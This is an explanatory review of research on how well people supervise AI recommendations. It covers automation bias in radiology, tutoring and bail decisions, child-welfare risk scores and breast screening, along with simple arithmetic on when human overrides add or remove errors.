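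But the effect of the money suggests that people could have been more careful. Where participants could choose whether to ask the AI, they asked it less often when a wrong answer would cost them money. With money at stake they also gave more right answers, although they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. The stakes were tiny, so these experiments can't show what people would do if they could lose a patient or a job. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" just as rarely when the AI is usually right.

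### Does expertise protect people?

Experts should be better at spotting wrong advice because they know more about the task. The clearest support comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), in which nine radiologists checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each of 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program and once without. The program itself had raised false alarms on ten of the scans, mostly by flagging harmless loops or widenings in a blood vessel.

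The three least experienced readers had worked in neuroradiology for a year or less. Without the AI program, they rated the places it had falsely flagged as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With the program, they did so in 7. Three board-certified radiologists gave that rating in 18 of 30 readings without the program and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Three specialist neuroradiologists gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program.

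A reader who goes from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" has become less sure but hasn't accepted the alarm. If only ratings of "likely present" or "certainly present" count as finding an aneurysm, the least experienced readers correctly cleared 81% of aneurysm-free patients without the program and 66% with it, a drop that could have been due to chance. They still recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false alarms, up from 9 without the program.

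The experienced mammogram readers did worse than the neuroradiologists. They were the least affected group in Dratsch's experiment, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. One possible reason is that a doctor can check a marked spot on a brain scan by looking closely, while BI-RADS categories are a matter of degree. Sánchez similarly suggests that people follow wrong advice when they can't easily check it, though no experiment in that review tested this. The aneurysm study also had only three readers at each level, so it can't show that neuroradiologists in general are unaffected by wrong suggestions.

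When the AI was wrong, student radiographers lost more accuracy than qualified staff. Students also reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for qualified staff. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

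Experts may follow less wrong advice because they follow less advice overall. In the tutoring experiment, the trained tutors followed 66.0% of GPT-4's wrong labels and 79.4% of its right ones. Lay participants followed 75.5% of the wrong labels and 86.6% of the right ones. The gap was similar for both groups, at 13 points for tutors and 11 for lay participants. The tutors were more sceptical, but there is little sign that they were better at telling which labels to distrust. They also had limited expertise. Their average age was 22, and without AI they judged the praise no more accurately than the lay participants did.

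The strongest case that expertise reduces automation bias comes from Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. They noticed that many of the studies that found automation bias had used online crowdworkers, typically on tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no automation bias all tested specialists doing their own kind of work. A few other studies of specialists at their usual work did find some bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

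Ziadeh and Knoche think motivation explains much of this pattern. Crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to check each recommendation. That is plausible, but specialists also know more than crowdworkers. In addition, most of the studies that found automation bias asked participants for uncertain predictions about the future, which are harder to check. The survey covers too few studies to separate the effect of motivation from the effects of knowledge and task difficulty.

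It also can't show that specialists are safe from wrong advice in their own work. Reading mammograms is part of a radiologist's job, yet both the simulated suggestions and the missed cancers badly misled the radiologists, although they were taking a test and no patient depended on their answers. Experiments with crowdworkers probably exaggerate how often specialists follow wrong advice, but specialists still follow a good deal of it.

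### From planted errors to everyday ones

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a good system's would be. It was wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms, 43% of the X-rays and 50% of the physicians' written cases. Sánchez concludes that the mammography experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening.

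A high error rate in a study could make people seem better at catching errors than they would be in practice. People who see several bad recommendations in a row may become suspicious and check more carefully, as the radiographers' falling trust suggests. A system that errs once in a hundred cases gives its users long runs of good advice, which may leave them unprepared for an error. Some researchers tried to reproduce the confidence that comes from such runs. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct, Chen and colleagues did the same with the first five, and Kim and colleagues began by showing their readers five aneurysms that the program had found. But a few minutes of good advice is a weak substitute for months of it. None of these researchers varied the error rate while keeping everything else the same, so their results can't show how much it matters.

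Other features of the experiments could make people look worse than they would be at work. A wrong answer harmed nobody, and participants often lacked information or equipment they would normally have. The radiographers did the study on their own devices, and 43% used a mobile phone to look for fractures. A doctor at work can usually examine the patient, look up old scans or ask a colleague. Doctors may also have reasons to follow advice they don't believe. Two of the aneurysm readers said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI's alarm for legal reasons, even if they doubted it.

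A larger share of alarms can also be false in practice than a system's overall accuracy suggests. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. If a program found 95% of aneurysms and raised a false alarm for 10% of people without one (both figures are invented), then among 1,000 people it would find 19 of the 20 aneurysms and raise 98 false alarms, so about five alarms in six would be false. Half of the scans in the aneurysm study contained a false alarm, far more than a radiologist would see in a normal week, but the share of alarms that were false may have been realistic.

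Missed findings are different because, when a disease is rare, even a mediocre program has few cases to miss. Many of the aneurysm readers assumed that the makers had tuned the program to miss very little, and they worried little about what it might have overlooked. In a test set that the researchers had deliberately filled with errors, the breast-screening readers found far fewer cancers when the AI failed to mark them. Such errors would be much rarer in ordinary screening, so a reader who had come to rely on the marks would have little opportunity to learn from the AI's misses.

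An older example from medical practice suggests that doctors catch more errors than the worst experimental results imply. *Black Box Warning*, an article about chatbots in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

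## How many of an AI's errors does a supervisor remove, and how many are added?

The clinicians who checked electrocardiograms that the software had misread rejected three quarters of its wrong diagnoses. That is a respectable catch rate, but it leaves out the recordings that the software read correctly. Clinicians who check every recording will also reject some correct diagnoses, and each of those rejections adds an error. A supervisor lowers the total number of errors only if she removes more than she adds.

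### The arithmetic of overriding

For a yes-or-no decision, three rates determine the result. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. The errors that the supervisor misses make up e(1 − c) of all decisions, and her needless overrides make up (1 − e)f. Together they give:

remaining error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without her, the error rate would simply be e. She removes ec and adds (1 − e)f, so supervision lowers the total only if

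c / f > (1 − e) / e

An AI that errs in 25% of cases gives three right recommendations for every wrong one. To remove more errors than she adds, its supervisor must be more than three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

A hypothetical supervisor catches 40% of the AI's errors and overrides 5% of its correct recommendations. In 400 cases, an AI with a 25% error rate makes 100 errors. She corrects 40 of them but overturns 15 of the 300 correct recommendations, which leaves 75 wrong decisions, or 18.75%. Her ratio of c to f is 8, well above the 3 she needs to reduce the total number of errors. The table shows her results with more and less accurate AIs if her two rates stayed the same.

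| AI's error rate | Ratio of c to f needed | Remaining error with this supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 32.5% |
| 25% | 3 | 18.75% |
| 10% | 9 | 10.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 7.75% |
| 1% | 99 | 5.55% |

The supervisor removes as many errors as she adds when the AI errs in one case out of nine. If the AI errs less often, she adds more errors than she removes, even though she is as good as before at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. To improve on an AI that errs in 1% of cases while still catching 40% of its errors, she would have to needlessly override no more than about one in 250 right recommendations.

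Real supervisors would probably not keep the same rates. Someone who knows that an AI is rarely wrong has reason to override it less, which would lower both c and f. Their final error rate would then be closer to the AI's own, but they would also catch fewer of its errors.

In yes-or-no decisions, supervision reduces the total number of errors if more than half of the supervisor's overrides are correct. An organisation can check this without measuring the AI's error rate, by having experts re-examine a sample of the cases in which the supervisor disagreed with the AI. The number of overrides also limits how many errors supervision can remove. People who use RisCanvi, a Catalan tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, so they can correct at most 3.2% of its assessments.

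Suppose a supervisor ignores the AI and decides every case herself. If she is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is, she will override 80% of its wrong recommendations and 20% of its right ones. She will be wrong in 20% of cases, which is an improvement only if the AI errs more often than that. A supervisor who is less accurate than the AI can still help, but only if she recognises which recommendations are doubtful and leaves the others alone.

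When a decision has more than two options, c should include only the errors that the supervisor replaces with the right answer, because she will sometimes reject one wrong answer and choose another.

### Supervisors who added more errors than they removed

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* provides all the numbers the formula needs. The 240 participants had all bought or evaluated used cars, but none professionally. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings from a German website were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

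Participants overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and right advice in 20.8%. The AI was wrong in 25% of trials, so they caught about 39% of its errors and wrongly overrode about 28% of its correct advice. The first rate was 1.4 times the second, but it had to be 3 times as high for them to remove as many errors as they added. Only about a third of their overrides were justified, and total error rose to about 36%, from the 25% they would have had by accepting all the advice.

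All four groups in the experiment saw the AI's overall verdict. One group saw no other advice from the AI, one also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, one also saw a written explanation, and one saw both additions. The table gives the results for each group, with the first two columns rounded.

| What participants saw | Catch rate | False override rate | Remaining error |
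|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 44% | 32% | 38.2% |
| Verdict and separate verdicts | 36% | 28% | 36.9% |
| Verdict and explanation | 40% | 28% | 36.1% |
| Verdict, separate verdicts and explanations | 35% | 23% | 33.1% |

The group that caught the most AI errors made the most mistakes overall, and the group that caught the fewest made the fewest. The differences in catch rate between the four groups could be due to chance, but the differences in false overrides are much too large for that. Participants with more information mainly followed the AI more often, which helped them because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

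The effect was clearest for cars on which the two separate verdicts agreed. When participants could see this agreement, their catch rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0%, but their false override rate also fell, from 29.2% to 20.0%, so their total error fell by 3.8 percentage points. The agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers had kept the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed.

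The tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues fits the same pattern. With one GPT-4 label in five wrong, participants needed a ratio above 4 to improve on the labels, and the trained tutors' ratio was about 1.7. By the formula, their remaining error was about 30%, compared with 20% for GPT-4 alone. Lay participants caught fewer errors but made fewer needless overrides, and their remaining error was about 26%.

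Neither experiment is representative of professional supervision. The car buyers earned a fixed payment however well they judged, and they never learned which of their answers were right. They also judged prices themselves with advice available, whereas a person whose job is to approve or reject the AI's decisions might need a stronger reason to override one. But the results show that people can catch about 40% of an AI's errors while total error rises substantially.

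### When some errors cost more than others

Counting all errors equally can make useful supervision look harmful. Suppose an AI reads scans from 1,000 patients and clears ten who have cancer. A radiologist recalls four of those ten for further tests, along with 50 healthy people the AI had cleared. Her net effect is 46 more errors, but many hospitals would accept 50 unnecessary appointments to find four cancers.

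To allow for this, let A be the cost of an error that the supervisor catches and B the cost of a needless override. Supervision then pays if

c / f > (1 − e) / e × B / A

The car buyers made about 2.1 needless overrides for every error they caught. Their supervision was therefore worthwhile only if an error they caught would have done more than 2.1 times as much harm as a needless override. The threshold is higher if the time they spent supervising is counted.

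An organisation that defends supervision on these grounds needs evidence that its supervisors catch the serious errors. A high overall catch rate isn't enough, because most of the errors they catch could be trivial.

### Better than people alone, worse than the AI alone

The most comprehensive evidence on how people and AI perform together comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The researchers found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, of the AI alone and of the two together. To compare the 370 results across different tasks, they converted them to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

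On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Following the AI most of the time raised people's score by 14 points, but their overrides left them 4 points below what they would have scored by following it every time. A company could truthfully report either the gain or the shortfall.

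Which comparison matters depends on what would happen otherwise. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI should compare doctors using the AI with doctors working alone. A bank deciding whether to have staff check its AI's loan decisions or let them take effect automatically should compare staff and AI together with the AI alone. The second comparison tests supervision, because the only difference is the supervisor.

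The average of −0.23 compares the combination with whichever did better alone, which was the AI in some experiments and people in others, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding people to an AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also analysed the two situations separately. When the AI was better alone, adding people made performance worse (g = −0.54). When people were better alone, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). In a bird identification task, for example, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Supervision cut the error rate from the AI's 27% to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made.

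Supervision therefore tended to work where people were better at the task than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, and it would explain why people and the AI together identified birds more accurately than either did alone. But part of the pattern would occur anyway, because a supervisor who is more accurate than the AI can lower the error rate by ignoring it, while a less accurate one has to choose well which recommendations to override.

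Organisations are most tempted to automate a decision when the AI is better at it than their staff. On this evidence, a human check is also most likely to add errors to those decisions. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so a review of newer experiments would probably include more tasks in which the AI outperforms people. These experiments can't show whether people have also become better at supervising AI.

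Results varied greatly around these averages, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only some of the variation. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose between set options. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also found signs that journals favour experiments in which the AI helps people, so the gain of 0.64 over people alone may be an overestimate. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner.

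Most of the experiments used a single measure such as accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that human involvement may still be worthwhile if people prevent rare but very harmful errors, as in radiology or bail decisions, and they call for measures that account for such harm. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and suggests randomised tests of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Few organisations will know how their AI performs without a supervisor unless they run such a test.

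### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), a working paper revised in November 2025, found that radiologists did not improve when they saw predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They saw some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

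The AI was a 2019 algorithm that used only the X-ray, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. Seeing the clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion on average, but seeing the AI's predictions didn't significantly improve them. The predictions did influence the radiologists, since the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%.

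The average combined gains and losses. Radiologists did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, but worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure of their own reading and worsened the performance of those who had been confident, usually with good reason, that nothing was there.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's prediction is six times as likely when the abnormality is present as when it is absent, given what the reader has already seen, the odds become 6 to 4, or 60%. To describe how actual radiologists depart from the rule, the researchers used an equation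 with two weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

An ideal reader has b = 1 and d = 1. In the version of the equation that best matched the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. With b at 0.26, evidence from the AI that should multiply the odds by 6 multiplies them by only about 1.6. A radiologist who started at 20% and gave her own reading full weight would end at about 28% instead of 60%.

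Underweighting the AI's advice cannot explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists' decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a radiologist who underweights the advice, but makes no other mistake, can only gain from it. She adjusts her judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the advice changes her decision, an ideal reader would have made the same change.

The harm came from a different mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow leads the AI to put the probability of disease at 30%. A radiologist who has already noticed the shadow and judged it harmless learns little from that figure. But if she treats it as a second doctor's separate finding, she counts the shadow twice and raises her estimate. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and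 60%, the radiologists' average estimate rose, whereas the ideal reader's would have fallen.

The researchers used their model to sort the radiologists' assessments by the expected effect of this double counting. In about 25% of assessments, the AI's advice should still help, and the radiologists' average error fell by 11.1 percentage points. In about 22%, double counting should push the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 4.3 points. In the remaining 54%, for which the model makes no clear prediction, the error rose by 3.3 points. Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost zero.

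Radiologists can therefore rely on an AI too little on average and still make errors by following it in particular cases. Telling them to trust it more would raise b, but they would still double-count the evidence they share with the AI. Telling them to trust it less would protect them from some bad advice, but they would also make even less use of the good advice they already underuse.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read which X-rays, valuing a radiologist's time at about $10 per patient. Given how radiologists actually behaved, the best arrangement assigned most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. When the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When its prediction was uncertain, unaided radiologists did better than the AI. If a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100,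 the AI would decide almost every case. If it cost a great deal more, radiologists would handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

That is close to the opposite of ordinary supervision, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then approves or changes it. The result is only a calculation from experimental data, since no hospital was run this way, and radiologists who knew that they received only the uncertain cases might read them differently. The participants also had little time to get to know the algorithm beyond seeing 50 examples before they began. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided a task between people and AI in advance. In those three, the combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the results are too few to rule out chance.

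### Frequent adjustments in the wrong places

Supervisors can do a bad job without approving everything. In an experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), participants changed most of the recommendations they received and made the results worse. In 2021, 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, using short profiles with nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background.

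Participants chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. The researchers had selected almost identical recommendations from the two. In one group, the recommendation became the final prediction. In the other, participants served as humans in the loop and could change the recommendation first.

The predictions that nobody could change were off by 17.4 percentiles on average, and those that supervisors could change were off by 18.0. The supervised predictions were only slightly less accurate, but this is a direct comparison with the recommendations alone. Supervisors adjusted 63% of the recommendations, although they could have accepted each one without typing anything.

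Participants also adjusted the least accurate recommendations less often, and by less, than the others. Sele and Chugunova classed the least accurate quarter of recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles from the true rank, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for large errors and 11.3 for smaller ones. The researchers conclude that participants failed as an "emergency brake", the role many people expect a supervisor to fill when they accept some loss of accuracy elsewhere.

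Participants had little chance of catching the model's large errors. They saw the same nine facts that the model used, had no special knowledge of American schools, and never learned how accurate their predictions were. A large error here often means that a student did much better or worse than the profile would suggest. A teacher who knew the student might have spotted some of these cases. The experiment therefore shows what happens when supervisors can change a recommendation but have no extra information to judge it by. Every adjustment is then a guess, and people who adjusted often were bound to make some predictions worse.

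The supervisors didn't seem to notice. Those who could change the recommendations rated their confidence in their predictions at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who couldn't.

Having the final say made people more willing to use the model. They chose it over the other person 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change it. The additional use brought no benefit in the experiment because the human recommendations were just as good. Outside the experiment, people who refuse an algorithm may fall back on something worse. If the same percentages applied and the alternative were off by more than about 24 percentiles on average, using the model more often would add more accuracy than bad adjustments removed. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova say the balance will depend on how reliable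 the tool is, how expert the supervisor is, and whether she can make sense of the information behind the recommendation.

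## Do supervisors catch AI errors in real workplaces?

The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had only the information the model had, and their mistakes harmed nobody. People who supervise an AI at work usually have information it lacks, and their decisions affect other people, so they may do better. This is hard to test because researchers can't plant wrong recommendations in real cases and seldom know which of the real recommendations were wrong. In one American county, however, a software fault produced wrong recommendations in real cases.

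### A hotline with faulty risk scores

At the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate each child's chances of being removed from home and of being reported again. The tool turns both estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score of any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also flags the case for "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wants to close the case needs a manager's approval.

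The county later discovered that the tool's database queries had sometimes wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could treat a family with several earlier cases as having none. The workers could still find the correct information in the county's records.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores a faulty tool had shown workers with the scores it should have shown. They could therefore identify the tool's errors without relying on the workers' decisions, which is rarely possible in studies of real workplaces. The workers were trained staff handling real reports and evidently didn't know about the fault, conditions that researchers couldn't ethically have created on purpose.

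The data cover 11,802 reports up to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Workers sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake. They responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent for investigation almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. Cases that should have been flagged were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

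The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. In the same band of scores, more than half of the investigations of underestimated cases led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

### How many wrong scores got through

Workers still investigated 57% of the cases with a mistaken flag and caught the other 43%. They also overrode about a third of all flags. If every override of a correct flag were a mistake, overriding flags at these rates would reduce total errors only when more than four flags in ten were wrong. But a worker may have a good reason not to investigate a family whose high score was calculated correctly, for instance because an investigation has only just ended.

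The county did not investigate about 40% of the underestimated reports in the 11-to-15 band. Nobody can say how many of those decisions were mistakes, because the county has no findings on families it didn't visit.

The gap between 66% and 57% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Cases that the tool flagged by mistake were generally less risky than those it flagged correctly, so workers would probably have investigated fewer of them even without seeing the flag. To see whether a wrong flag influenced workers, one has to compare these cases with similar unflagged ones. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) did this in a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using a statistical model that adjusted for the correct score, the type of allegation, the worker and the month. Workers seemed more likely to investigate cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, and those investigations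 seemed less likely to lead to help for the family. Only 41 cases had a wrong flag, and neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Still, both results point towards automation bias in a setting where workers had to justify disagreeing with the tool.

The evidence on scores that were too low is firmer. Workers investigated these cases more often than cases with the same correct score and no error. One possible explanation is that the families differed. The fault could only lose history that a family already had, so it probably affected families with long records most, and they may have been at higher risk than even their correct scores indicated. Workers also had the call and the file to go by, so they could have responded to what they heard and read without noticing that anything was wrong with the score.

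Most of the errors were also small. Among cases that should have had a flag, the displayed score was usually high anyway, and Fogliato and colleagues report that only 10% were off by more than five points.

The workers did take the tool into account. After its launch, the share of cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those whose correct score merited a flag. They generally followed the tool but departed from it in many of the cases where it was wrong, which makes this the best field evidence that supervision can work. However, these errors were easier to catch because the workers had the correct data and the tool didn't. A bad conclusion drawn from correct records would be harder to catch, since the records wouldn't contradict it.

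De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that experience also helped, since many of the workers had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed. The researchers are unsure whether staff who started later would do as well, and whether the tool should have explained its scores. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the file.

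### How caseworkers talk about a score

Transcripts of caseworkers' recorded discussions at work help explain how they can use a score without following it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When the caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on a family's past or on particular risk factors.

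If workers elsewhere behave this way, the size of an error matters less than the resulting score. An error that turns an 18 into a 10 may do little harm, because the worker will rely on her own judgement, but one that turns a 10 into a 20 will get her attention.

A randomised trial suggests that combining workers' judgement with an algorithm can benefit children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm for some of 4,681 cases and withheld it for the rest. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm freed them to concentrate on information it didn't cover. The researchers also projected that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, but the trial didn't test this, because the algorithm never decided a case by itself. The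 fall in injuries doesn't show how many of the algorithm's errors the workers caught.

### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in an American city, who decide whether defendants go home or wait for trial in jail. By law, the judges are supposed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, where misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. An algorithm scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on each of these two risks and recommends release or detention. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

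To find out whether the overrides were right, a researcher needs to know what each defendant would have done if released. Court records show this only for defendants who were released. If a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, the records can't show whether she prevented a crime or locked up a harmless person. Studying only the released defendants doesn't solve the problem, because judges chose whom to release.

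Angelova and colleagues got round this selection problem by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random within a shift, which means each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among the people they release must be close to the rate for all defendants. For each of the 62 judges, the researchers plotted the release rate against the misconduct rate among released defendants. They then fitted a line, extended it to a release rate of 100%, and estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if all were released.

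They repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score to find the misconduct rate the algorithm would have achieved at different release rates. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge would do worse than the algorithm only if she chose the wrong people to release, and not merely because she preferred to release more people than its designers did.

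Most judges picked the wrong people to release. If the city had followed the algorithm's recommendations in every case, it would have released just over 80% of defendants, and about 13.8% of those would have committed misconduct. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, which is higher than the estimated rate for all defendants. If these figures are right, only about 9% of the people the judges kept in jail would have committed misconduct, though this calculation relies on a rough estimate.

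About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues give the same 90% in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*. The result was similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or the estimated social cost of each offence, so judges don't seem to do worse because they care more about some kinds of misconduct than others.

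### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges improved on the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were also no more experienced. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were less likely to be in this group, and no other background characteristic clearly predicted performance.

The difference seems to come from how the judges used information that the algorithm ignored. Before a hearing that usually lasts less than five minutes, each judge reads a report that includes the detailed charges, the defendant's living situation, and any warning from a court officer about mental illness or a threat to a witness. Judges in this city generally base their decisions on the report.

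Angelova and colleagues tested this by building models that predicted the judges' decisions from only the information the original algorithm used. The better judges outperformed the models of their own behaviour, so they must have had useful information when they departed from their usual pattern. The weaker judges did worse than their models, so their departures mostly added noise.

The researchers found several sources of this noise. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk, and too little to the officers' warnings, which are a better one. After hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants in other cases, without any detectable gain in safety. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The better judges put more weight on mental health,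 drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, and they more often released people on condition that they accept treatment or counselling.

These comparisons are less certain than the overall result. The researchers couldn't reliably rank individual judges, so they called a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. That group will include some judges who were no better than the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also notes the small number of judges and treats the evidence about private information as suggestive.

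### A randomised test of a bail algorithm

Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, dealt with the missing outcomes differently. In their trial, judges saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendations in a randomly chosen set of cases. This made the two groups of defendants alike on average, so the judges' accuracy with and without the tool can be compared.

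Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each set, and the same unknown number in each would offend if released without cash bail. Without the tool, judges release 800 people in this way and 120 of them offend. With it, they release 780 and again 120 offend. The judges have missed 120 future offenders in both sets, so they must have stopped equally many. The 20 extra people who had to pay bail would not have offended. The tool has made the decisions worse, and the researcher can tell this without knowing what any one of those 20 people would have done. (The figures are invented.)

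In the real trial, the recommendations did not make the judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate. Decisions made by the tool alone or by a large language model would have been less accurate than the judges' own.

This seems to contradict the finding that algorithms beat most judges, but the two groups of researchers studied different tools and decisions, and asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk, and set the cut-off to match each judge's release rate. A tool can rank people well and still recommend harsh treatment for too many of them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of a bail tool called the Public Safety Assessment, concluded that the tool's recommendations might be needlessly severe unless a new crime was considered harmful enough. A judge who is more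 lenient than an overly severe tool can improve on its decisions even if she ranks defendants no better than it does.

Judges may also be better at resisting harsh errors than lenient ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She thinks the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, so it would influence the judge whether or not it is right.

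### Breast screening

Screening trials can follow patients until many of the missed cancers are found. The largest trial with results is MASAI, which included more than 100,000 women in Sweden. Half had the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, an AI program scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. They could see the AI's score and, for the higher-risk examinations, its marks on suspicious areas. A radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back.

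In 2025 the trial's researchers reported that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. False alarms were about equally common, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. In 2026 the researchers reported on interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.

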